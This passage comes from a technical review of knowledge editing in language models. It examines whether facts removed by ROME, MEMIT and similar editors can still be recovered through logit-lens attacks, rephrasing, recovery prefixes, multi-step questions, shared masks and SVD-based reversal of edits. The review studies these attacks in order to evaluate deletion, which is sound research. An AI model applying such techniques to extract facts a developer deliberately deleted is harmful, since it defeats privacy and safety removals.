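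When ROME replaced true answers with false ones on CounterFact, the logit lens still found the true answer in 99% of cases. The edited model gave the false answer with near certainty, yet its hidden states were as revealing as those of the unedited model. On zsRE, the lens found the true answer in only 21% to 45% of cases. Patil and colleagues don't explain this difference, so it would be a mistake to treat 99% as typical of replacement edits. The same CounterFact edits also resisted rephrasing better than ROME edits with any other target, so a test on prompts alone would have ranked them first, even though they did worst on hidden states.

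The old answer could generally be recovered more often after a MEMIT edit than after a ROME edit. Patil and colleagues point out that MEMIT also did less damage to other facts and often changed the target fact less completely, so the difference may be due to weaker edits rather than to MEMIT spreading the change over several layers.

### Hiding the answer from the logit lens

The maximum-entropy target tries to make the intermediate rankings uninformative. If $D^{(\ell)}_y$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to word $y$ at layer $\ell$, the edit maximises

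$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} H\big(D^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad H(D) = -\sum_y D_y \log D_y$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all words are equally likely. With two words, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. An edit that gets close to an even split over the whole vocabulary leaves "Seattle" ranked no higher than an unrelated word such as "spoon".

With ROME on GPT-J, this cut recovery from the hidden states to between 1.7% and 2.9%. Patil and colleagues count this as partly a success against an unforeseen attack, because they designed the target with the top-words attack in mind, not the rising-words one. But the layers they flattened (8, 9 and 16 to 28) include every layer that either attack reads.

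Rephrasing still recovered 27.9% of the CounterFact answers, about as many as with "dummy". Flattening the states for one wording evidently did little to protect against other wordings. Results were also worse on other models. In GPT-2 XL, the rising-words attack recovered 41.4% of the answers after the maximum-entropy edit, which protected them no better than fact erasure. In Llama 2 7B, the lens recovered less than 5%, but rephrasing recovered 52.9%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 17 points.

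Patil and colleagues tried to defend against rephrased prompts by including five paraphrases of each fact in the edit. This worked when the attacker used exactly those five, but failed when the wording differed at all. A more forceful version did make rephrasing less effective at recovering the fact, but it lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. With ROME on CounterFact, adding the paraphrases also made the fact easier to recover from the hidden states. The top-words attack succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% under plain fact erasure.

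### What would the list contain if the model had never known?

Some of these successes may be good guesses. One CounterFact prompt asks for the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. A model that had never read about her could guess French from her name, and a list of 20 languages would probably include it. "The Space Needle is in the city of" is harder to complete by guessing, but a list of 20 large American cities might well include Seattle.

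Patil and colleagues selected facts that GPT-J knew, so there was something to delete. They didn't run the attacks on facts the model had never learned. If the right answer had appeared in the list 15% of the time for those facts, guessing could account for about half of the 29% from rephrasing. If it had appeared 30% of the time, rephrasing would have given no evidence that the deleted facts survived.

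Guessing can't plausibly explain the highest rates. zsRE includes questions such as the year a tank entered service, and 20 guesses would not be right 89% of the time on questions like that. To tell whether guessing explains the middling rates, one would need the control and a fair way to match known facts to unknown ones.

The control also matters for interpreting the low rates, because an uninformed model would sometimes list Seattle, probably more than 2% of the time. If so, the maximum-entropy edit has made the hidden states less informative than an uninformed model's. That may protect the answer on that prompt, but it does not show that the weights have lost it.

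### Contexts that bring the old answer back

Newer models and editors have the same weakness. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the usual prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. The paper tests seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. After an edit that changes the president of the United States to Donald Trump, putting the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt could bring back "Joe Biden".

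These are the percentages of their CounterFact probes on which edited Llama 3 gave the old answer:

| Method | Summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question stating the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

All three methods had perfect efficacy scores on the same facts, and ROME and MEMIT scored 94% or more on paraphrases. AlphaEdit, which protects existing knowledge most strictly, reverted most often on the first two kinds of prefix. But on Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT reverted more often than AlphaEdit.

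Xie and colleagues built the test set behind these rates by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and an older editor called MEND, and keeping only the probes that produced the old answer with at least one of them. The rates therefore measure how well prefixes that work against at least one editor work in general, not the chance that an edited model will revert.

All three prefixes contain the old answer. Language models often copy words from their context, so even a model trained on no text about Joe Biden might continue with his name after it appears ten times in the prefix. Reversion is therefore weaker evidence that the fact survives in the weights than Patil and colleagues' results, where the attacker supplies no answer. An attacker who doesn't know the old answer can't write such a prefix, although it could help someone confirm a guess. Reversion is still a serious defect for an editor who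 wants to update a fact, because users will mention the old president in ordinary conversation.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied internal states from a run with the prefix into a run without it. Copying the state at the prompt's last token had the most effect in the late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one. Copying the state at the subject's last token had its effect in earlier layers. It made the new answer less probable without making the old one more probable, and the old answer still ranked lower.

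Xie and colleagues traced the late reversal to a few attention heads. Zeroing these heads' outputs in Llama 3 edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%, so it removed only part of the effect. They also broke each head's output matrix into separate directions and chose those that contributed most to the old answer. Some of these decode to the old answer under the logit lens, which is not very surprising given how they were chosen. The experiments don't show whether the heads retrieve stored knowledge or copy a name from the prefix, since both would produce the same results. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) connects this kind of reversion to over-attention, a distortion of the model's attention that edits introduce.

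*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes MEMENTO, a method that puts a recovery prefix before the prompt in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix reduced the edit's contribution at the edited layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The original answer then regained support through the later layers, and the model's internal states came to resemble those of the unedited model given the same prefix.

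The formula for the edited matrix suggests that a prefix can do this by moving the key at "Needle" away from the edit's input direction, which shrinks the correction, while leaving enough of the key to retrieve the old value. In GPT-J, the prefix reduced the edit to about an eighth of its usual effect. If the prefix gives no hint of the answer, this is a clear case of relocated access, because the fact is still there and the model can retrieve it in a different context.

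### Reversed statements

The tests so far were all attempts to draw out the edited fact itself. Researchers have also tested related knowledge, and those results are easy to misread as evidence about whether the fact was removed.

Suppose an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. If the edited model still answers "the Space Needle" when asked for a famous tower in Seattle, the old association has survived in reverse. Asking for a famous tower in Paris tests only whether the new fact has spread to the reverse direction. An answer of "the Eiffel Tower" means it hasn't, but doesn't show whether the old fact is still stored.

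Most tests address the first kind of question. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced the BAKE benchmark to check whether edited models can recall a new fact in both directions, and found serious deficiencies in most methods. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' own warning that each edit works in only one direction.

The order in which a model reads and predicts words may be one reason edits fail on reversed questions, but letting a model predict words in any order doesn't solve the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. These models can represent the reversed question directly, but an edit fitted to one key may still have no effect on it. The paper's remedy is to build keys from both sides of the statement and install both.

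### Facts that follow from an edit

If Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his league and probably his country of residence change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, pairs thousands of edits with about 19 to 27 test questions each. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for example, some questions ask about facts that should change, such as the brother's profession, and others about facts that should stay the same, such as the person's mother. Before scoring, the researchers excluded failed edits and questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit.

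On average, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND got between 38% and 66% of these questions right, depending on the model and the set of facts. They got at least 86.8% right when the question used another name for the same subject. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. For example, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on the logical consequences of randomly chosen facts, but 5.5% when the facts were about well-known subjects.

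Propagation scores don't measure whether the old fact survives. A model that had lost "Seattle" entirely and stored nothing in its place would fail every question about the consequences of moving the tower to Paris, because it wouldn't have the new location to reason from. A failure to propagate shows that the edit was narrow. Evidence that the old fact survives would be the model giving the old answer, or a consequence it could only have derived from that answer.

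Cohen and colleagues examined the outputs from 200 failures per model after ROME edits and sorted them into three groups.

| Model | Gave the original answer | Declined or said "unknown" | Wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

Only a fifth to a quarter of the failures returned the original answer. The share may be higher among questions whose answer the edit should change, because the failures also include questions whose answer should stay the same, and on those the original answer counts as a success.

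An edited model may give an answer that fits the original fact even if the edit removed that fact. If it still says that the Space Needle is in Washington State, it may have stored that separately instead of deriving it from Seattle. The sentence "The Space Needle is in Washington" could easily have appeared in its training data. In that case, the state is a second fact that the edit didn't cover, and the first may still be gone. This hardly helps someone who wants the location deleted, because the state reveals most of it.

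Some of an edited model's failures come from accidental damage to other facts. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on artificial facts about 200 entities, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. After a ROME edit, the models still gave the right answer for over 99% of other facts with the same relation, but for only 17% to 57% of other facts about the edited subject. This makes sense because, in ROME, questions about the same subject produce similar keys and so receive more of the correction. If an edited model can no longer give the Space Needle's height, the edit has probably disturbed that fact by accident. The model might then fail a test of connected knowledge whether or not it still stores "Seattle".

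Propagation can also succeed without any removal. Cohen and colleagues got their best results with a baseline that, like IKE, changes only the prompt, putting "Imagine that" and the new fact at the start. On LLaMA 7B, this baseline beat ROME by 29 points on average.

### Questions with several steps

Answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires two facts. If an edit changes the prime minister a model names from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer to this question should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with questions that require chains of two to four facts. One part of the benchmark uses invented changes, and another uses 1,868 cases based on real changes between 2021 and 2023. The benchmark includes only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and it counts a case as correct if the model answers any of three versions of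 the question correctly.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions, direct answer | Multi-step questions, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

These scores are for the invented changes. The first row counts old answers and the other two count new ones, so the fall from 40.5% to 7.4% doesn't mean the model kept giving the old answer in the remaining cases. GPT-J answered most of these questions incorrectly before any edit, even though it could answer correctly about each fact in the chain separately.

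Writing out the steps helped the edited models, and more so with ROME. We would expect this if the edit depends on a particular key. Once the model has written "The British Prime Minister is", the text is nearly the same as the prompt the edit was fitted to. When the model answers directly, it retrieves the fact in some other way.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) identifies another way a model can retrieve the old answer after an edit. When a question names the subject, the model retrieves the fact at the subject's position, in the shallow MLP layers. When the model has to work out the subject first, it retrieves the same fact at the last token, in deeper MLP layers that ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged. In the paper's example, a model edited to give Spain a different capital still answers "Madrid" if it first has to work out that the country is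 Spain.

This is better evidence of survival than a low score, because the model gives the old answer itself and the paper shows a route that could supply it. It also reveals a practical gap in deletion by editing, since someone could ask for the city of "the tower built for the 1962 world's fair" and get "Seattle" through layers that the edit never touched. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests whether it helps to write the same fact into several layers of GPT-J, using 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. To delete a fact, an engineer would similarly have to edit each layer that can supply it.

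A multi-step question can still return an old answer simply because the model learned that answer directly. Newspapers must often have described Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, so a model could have linked her to the office without going through Boris Johnson.

Later work confirms that these questions are hard, but disagrees about which are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) names two-step questions and notes that performance falls as steps are added, while *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical consequences. Cohen and colleagues' averages for GPT-2 XL suggest that which are harder depends on the editor. ROME scored lower on logical consequences (26.5%) than on two-step questions (about 38%), but MEND scored 39.1% and no more than 17%, respectively. Zhong and colleagues' solution, MeLLo, keeps the edited facts in an external memory and has the model check each step against it. It far outperforms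 the weight editors on their benchmark, again with all the old facts still in the weights.

### Other languages

An edit made in English often fails to change the model's answer in Korean or Spanish. *CLM-Bench* (2026) compares the changes that an editing method computes for the same fact in different languages, and finds that their directions are nearly orthogonal. An English edit therefore moves the model's state in a direction that has very little effect on the Korean answer.

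*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) distinguishes two ways an edit made in one language can fail in another. When the question comes in the other language, the edit may barely change the model's state, or it may shift that state in the wrong direction. The second problem persists across languages and layers, even with the best layer chosen separately for each fact. Aligning the representations of different languages helps the edit spread but doesn't consistently make it succeed.

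Edits made in one language do sometimes carry over to others. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports this for its method, LangEdit. The paper tests the method by, for example, teaching a model in English that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC and then asking about it in Spanish.

As with the other tests of connected knowledge, a failed transfer shows only that the edit didn't carry the new fact into the other language. But an edit that barely changes the model's state on a Korean question can't have removed much of what the model retrieves to answer it. If the model could say in Korean that the Space Needle is in Seattle before the edit, it probably still can. *CLM-Bench* also finds that when one edit covers several languages, its direction is almost exactly the sum of the directions for each language alone.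 An engineer can therefore edit several languages at once, but has to include every language in which someone might ask.

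## How does an edit produce its new answer, and can it be undone?

After a ROME edit, the model gives the new answer almost every time, yet attackers can still recover many of the old ones. The edit may have replaced the stored fact in one place and missed other copies, or it may have left the fact intact and added something that overrides it. Researchers have tried to find out which by editing different layers and by undoing edits.

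### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, which measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers when saved activations replace noisy ones. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction separately for each fact.

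The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the fraction of the lost probability that this recovered. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured success by the rewrite score for the new answer.

Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, away from layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. Edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

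Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues still reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and with a tracing method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them.

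Knowing where causal tracing locates a fact didn't help erase it either. The researchers tested five editing aims, including fact erasure, with four editing methods, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the aim was to make the model give the right answer to the noisy input used in tracing, an aim with little practical value.

Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 add 9 points to the score for "Seattle", and ROME makes layer 6 add 15 points for "Paris". The model answers "Paris" and the rewrite score is nearly perfect, even if layers 16 to 20 still add their 9 points. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the old fact.

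This weakens one argument for ROME's account of memory, since Meng and colleagues had used successful edits to support what tracing suggested. Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, and Hase and colleagues still think it shows which activations carry a fact. They leave the override hypothesis for later work to test.

Editing almost any layer can make the model give a new answer, but deleting the old answer requires finding the layers that hold it. The rewrite score doesn't show whether those layers have been found.

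### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes an explanation for how the override works, starting from an experiment in which a single set of deletions undoes thousands of different edits.

The mask $K$ is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written $\hat W \odot K$, keeps a weight where the mask has a 1 and sets it to zero where the mask has a 0. The mask doesn't restore a weight's value from before the edit.

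For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of the model. During training they swapped in one edited matrix after another and applied the same mask to all of them, adjusting the mask to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta D_{KL} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\!\big(0,\; 3 - \log P(o \mid x) + \log P(o^* \mid x)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's outputs are from the unedited model's. The second penalises the mask if the share $s$ of weights it removes exceeds 10%. The third penalises it unless the old answer $o$ is about 20 times as probable as the new answer $o^*$. Training therefore requires the old answers and the unedited model's outputs for those 3,000 facts.

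The test used 1,700 other facts with the same ten relations. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts together and trained the mask on the last of the edited layers, then applied that mask to a model with 1,000 different edits. Each combination of model and editor had its own mask.

| Editor and model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, unseen edits | Same first choice as the unedited model, unseen edits |
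|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 1.7% of cases after ROME and 7.2% after MEMIT.

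The recovery may be closer to complete than the table suggests. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the false answer in about 22% of CounterFact records, so it would score only about 78% on a typical sample. The masked model's 82% is at least as high, although its mask was trained to favour true answers.

The mask achieved this without badly damaging the model. Editing GPT-2 XL with ROME raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and applying the mask lowered it to 25.7. But in Llama 3.2 edited with MEMIT, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

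ROME had made large changes to only 18% of the weights that the learned mask removes, so the mask does more than delete ROME's changes. Zeroing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits, as expected, but the mask needs only a third as many deletions in GPT-2 XL. Its deletions are concentrated in a few of the 1,600 output dimensions, and in one of them it removes 74.6% of the weights.

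### The over-attention account

The researchers measured how much each MLP and attention layer adds to the score of the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited MLP's contribution about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. The attention layers after it also contributed much more. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced smaller changes at each edited layer, followed by a similar rise in attention contributions.

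Applying the mask removed these attention peaks and left the later MLPs' contributions mostly unchanged. *One Mask to Rule Them All* concludes that the edits work through over-attention. The edited matrix writes such a strong signal for "Paris" that later attention layers take too much from it, and "Seattle" no longer reaches the output even though the model still encodes it.

The strong signal is well supported, at least in GPT-2 XL, but the evidence for excess attention is less direct. What an attention layer adds to a score depends both on how much weight it gives each earlier position and on the vector at that position. If an edit puts "Paris" into the vector at "Needle", an attention head that always copies from that position will add more to the score for "Paris" without giving the position any more weight than before. Meng and colleagues' account of ordinary recall predicts the same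 rise. To test whether extra attention is needed, one could run the edited model with its attention weights fixed at their pre-edit values. If the model still answers "Paris", the edit doesn't depend on extra attention.

The evidence that later MLPs still supply the old fact is also incomplete. Part of the evidence is that their contributions to the new answer in the edited model resemble their contributions to the old answer in the original model. Because the two answers are different words, this resemblance doesn't show that the MLPs still retrieve "Seattle". A more useful comparison comes from GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT, where the edited layers contributed more to the old answer than they had before the edit. This is hard to reconcile with the edit simply replacing the old fact, although an edit that strengthens the layer's whole output could raise the scores of many words.

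To test whether ROME could work around the mask, the researchers then kept it active while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights structurally necessary for editing, which is too strong, because more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The mask also deletes part of the matrix that ROME writes to, so we would expect some loss of success whatever the mechanism. Repeating the test with a random mask that removes the same number of weights from each output dimension would show how much of the fall is due to the particular weights chosen.

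### Suppressed or overwritten?

*One Mask to Rule Them All* also concludes that ROME and MEMIT can't truly overwrite knowledge and only suppress its retrieval.

Recovery on unseen facts is good evidence that the masked model still contained the old answers. A fixed pattern of zeros trained on other subjects can't encode the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. It could encode something more general, such as a bias towards common true answers. The 1,700 test facts share only 204 old answers and use the same relations as the training facts. To check this, the researchers applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits with ten new relations. The models preferred the old answer in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2, so such a bias can explain only part of the result.

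But this doesn't show where in the model the old answers were. As the two-by-two example showed, ROME overwrites the value for the exact key it edits. So the paper's conclusion, even if it is right about the model as a whole, is wrong about the matrix in this narrow sense.

"Seattle" could still come back in three ways. The new value $v_*$ may contain some of it, since ROME's loss doesn't prevent this. Other wordings may still retrieve it from the edited matrix. Other layers may also supply it without using this matrix. In any of these cases, the mask would weaken the signal for "Paris" enough for "Seattle" to become the model's answer. MEMIT adds a fourth way, since its least-squares compromise can leave part of the old value in place even for the edited key.

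An experiment could separate the edited matrix's effect from that of the other layers. Researchers would take an edited model with the mask applied, choose a second landmark that the model has no information about, and save each MLP's output at the last token of that landmark's name. They would then ask the model where the Space Needle is, replacing the outputs of the edited layer's MLP, all the other MLPs, or both with the saved ones. They would need to give the edited matrix the same Space Needle key each time, because changes in earlier layers would otherwise alter it.

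| | Other MLPs respond to the Space Needle | Other MLPs respond to the unknown landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Masked matrix responds to the Space Needle | "Seattle", as in the mask experiment | "Seattle" only if the masked matrix helps to supply it |
| Masked matrix responds to the unknown landmark | "Seattle" only if other layers can supply it | No better than a guess |

If "Seattle" were more likely than a guess in the bottom right cell, the embeddings or attention layers would have to hold part of the fact. The bottom left cell would show that other layers can supply the answer, but they may not have done so before the edit, since later layers can compensate for a missing contribution (self-repair). Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP's output generally has a negligible effect, so the top right cell would probably show little recovery. If so, most of what the mask recovers comes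 from layers that ROME never changed.

### Reversing an edit from the edited weights alone

Training the mask required thousands of known edits and the original model's outputs. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what someone can do with only the edited model. The paper aims to help users detect and remove false facts that an attacker has inserted, but the same techniques would also help someone who downloads an edited model and wants to recover what its developer tried to delete.

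A tracing method identifies the new answer from the edited matrix. The input is always the same five meaningless tokens. Researchers swap one edited matrix after another into the model and train another part of the network to output the answer that each edit inserted. After training on 600 ROME edits, the method identified the new answer for edits outside the training set in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. For relations absent from the training edits, accuracy ranged from 87% to nearly 100%.

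For the Space Needle, this method would output "Paris", which doesn't indicate that the original answer was Seattle. If the developer had used "dummy" as the replacement, the method would presumably output "dummy", revealing that someone had deleted something but not what.

Reversal is more relevant to whether the old fact survives. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms ordered from strongest to weakest:

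$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, and it is large enough to appear among the strongest terms. In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical directions). The similarity was 0.77 for GPT-J and only 0.20 for Llama 3, because the update in Llama 3 was spread across several terms. Youssef and colleagues drop the first few terms and use the rest.

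They tried this on 310 ROME edits. These are the best results for each model:

| Model | Terms dropped | Next token matches the unedited model | Model still gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Someone without the original model couldn't check which number of terms works best, but the results change little between 10 and 15.

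A match means only that the next token is the same as the unedited model's, and that token may carry no factual information. In one reversal of an AlphaEdit edit, the unedited GPT-2 XL's completion was that Concha Espina died at "the age of 84" and the repaired model's was "the age of 87", which counts as a match because both begin with "the". In another case, an edit had made Llama 3 output that Doug Paisley was a citizen of Belgium. After the reversal its answer was the United States, while the unedited model's is Canada. Other facts did come back, such as the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Athens, but the match rates probably overstate how many old facts the method recovers.

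Some editing methods are harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best match rate was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral 7B. Reversing AlphaEdit edits required dropping 475 terms in GPT-2 XL to reach 81%, and 2,162 in Llama 3 to reach 64%. Tracing recovered AlphaEdit's new answer less than 3% of the time. Youssef and colleagues think that AlphaEdit's projection, which protects existing facts, keeps the update from standing out.

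Their method can also help detect edits to a model. They dropped between 0 and 15 terms and had GPT-J continue 100 ordinary passages. It produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage if ROME had edited the matrix, and 1.37 if not.

These results show that a ROME edit is less secure than its formula might suggest. Only someone who knows the update can subtract it exactly, but the update is often prominent enough for anyone with the model file to estimate it. However, these edits all inserted a specific false answer. An edit towards "dummy" should leave a similarly strong signal, but fact erasure doesn't promote any particular word, so it may be harder to find this way.

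Reversing the edit, like applying the mask, does not show where the old fact is stored. Dropping the strongest terms removes most of the contribution from $v_*$, but the answer that then appears may come from the rest of the matrix or from another layer.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole terms removes every edit that shares them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo chosen edits in a model that contains many. Someone must first identify which subjects and relations to restore, but the method doesn't need the old answers, the original model or a list of the other edits.

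Their method splits the edited matrix into its strongest terms and the rest, which it leaves alone. Each entry of the vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ in the strong terms gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks it. The method then restores each vector to its original length and puts the matrix back together. The researchers train the gates to reproduce the output the model gives on the chosen facts when all the strong terms are removed, as in Youssef and colleagues' reversal. A penalty limits changes at every token except the subject's last.

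They edited 100 CounterFact facts and then tried to undo 50 of the edits. In the table, "undone" is the share of those 50 for which the next token matches the original model's. "Kept" is the share of the other 50 for which it still matches the edited model's.

| Model | ROME, undone | ROME, kept | MEMIT, undone | MEMIT, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 90% | 62% | 70% |
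| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 84% | 59% | 55% |

Before the reversal, between 21% and 47% of the facts to be undone already matched, because the test used rephrased prompts, on which an edit sometimes has no effect.

Jiang and colleagues compared the gates with a simpler approach that used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the same target. On CounterFact with ROME, the simpler approach preserved more of the other edits than the gates did in all three models. On zsRE, the gates did better, keeping 77% of the other edits in GPT-2 XL compared with 47% for AlphaEdit.

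They trained the gates on rephrased prompts, so they also tested the wording used in the original edit. For Mistral 7B edited with ROME, the KL divergence from the original model's output fell from 7.2 to 1.4 on that wording. On the rephrased prompts, it fell to 0.1. The reversal carries over to the edit's original wording, but much less completely.

The results suggest that 100 edits remain fairly separate inside one matrix, at least in these models, so someone might be able to recover one deleted fact without disturbing the other edits. But the gates are trained to imitate the result of removing all the strong terms, so they can do little better than that removal, and they won't bring back "Seattle" if it doesn't.

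### Editing back

The most obvious way to undo an edit is to make another one in the opposite direction. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, treat reversibility as something to measure. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_2$ for the weights after an edit and a revert, the model is reversible to the extent that

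$$d(M_{\theta_2}) \approx d(M_{\theta_0}) \quad \text{for every measure } d \text{ in a chosen set}$$

Their measures cover the edited fact, rephrased prompts, facts about similar subjects, and perplexity. Reversing an edit doesn't require restoring the original weights. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. If a model gives "Seattle" again but has become worse at locating other landmarks, the edit is only partly reversible.

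One study tested single cycles of editing and reverting on CounterFact, with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Perplexity changed very little in most cases. ROME occasionally made a model collapse, but MEMIT did not. The study concludes that such editing can be both stable and reversible. It also found that editing often improved on the original model's performance, and suggests that editing can reinforce a fact.

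ROME's formula helps to explain how a revert can succeed without restoring the weights. Suppose that the second edit uses the same key and the same $C$ as the first, with a new value $v_S$ that produces "Seattle". With $u$ for the edit's input direction, scaled so that $u^Tk_* = 1$, the two updates combine to give

$$W'' = W + (v_S - Wk_*)\,u^T$$

The value for "Paris" is gone, and the matrix is now $W$ with a single edit towards "Seattle". It equals $W$ only if gradient descent happens to find $v_S = Wk_*$. The edit may well make the model more confident in "Seattle" than it was originally. In practice the two keys may differ slightly, which would leave a small trace of "Paris".

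Behavioural reversibility is useful to a developer who has made a bad edit, but it isn't evidence that the old fact survived, because the second edit supplies the old answer. The second edit could restore "Seattle" even if the first had removed every trace of it from the model.

### Switching off a hook

A hooked ablation is much easier to undo, because deleting the hook restores the original model exactly, with nothing to estimate and no second edit that could cause damage. Some editors are just as easy to undo. Caddeo and colleagues describe SoLA, which stores each edit in a separate small module that a routing mechanism turns on or off, so removing the module restores the original behaviour.

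The methods of undoing a change differ in what they require, and in whether success says anything about the old fact.

| Way of undoing the change | What it requires | What success shows about the old fact |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hook | Control of the code that runs the model | It was in the weights all along |
| Reload the original matrix, or subtract the update | The original matrix or the exact update | Nothing, because these may supply what the edited file lacks |
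| Edit back | The old answer | Nothing, because the second edit supplies it |
| Apply a shared mask | Other edits with known old answers, and the original model's outputs for them | The edited model still held it, if it wasn't among the training edits |
| Drop or gate the strongest terms | The edited model and knowledge of which layer or facts to restore | The edited model still held it, if the answer itself returns and is more than a guess |

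Folding an ablation into the weights makes it harder to undo than either a hook or a ROME edit. ROME adds a strong term, which a spectral method can look for and remove. Folding replaces a matrix $W$ with $PW$, which deletes its output along the direction $\hat v$. Someone who has only the edited file can probably find that direction, because $\hat v^T(PW) = 0$ for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which is very unlikely in an ordinary model. But the deleted numbers, $W^T\hat v$, can't be calculated from $PW$ alone. Recovering the fact would depend on whether the model also encodes it along other directions.

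## Does the removal survive further training, compression and more edits?

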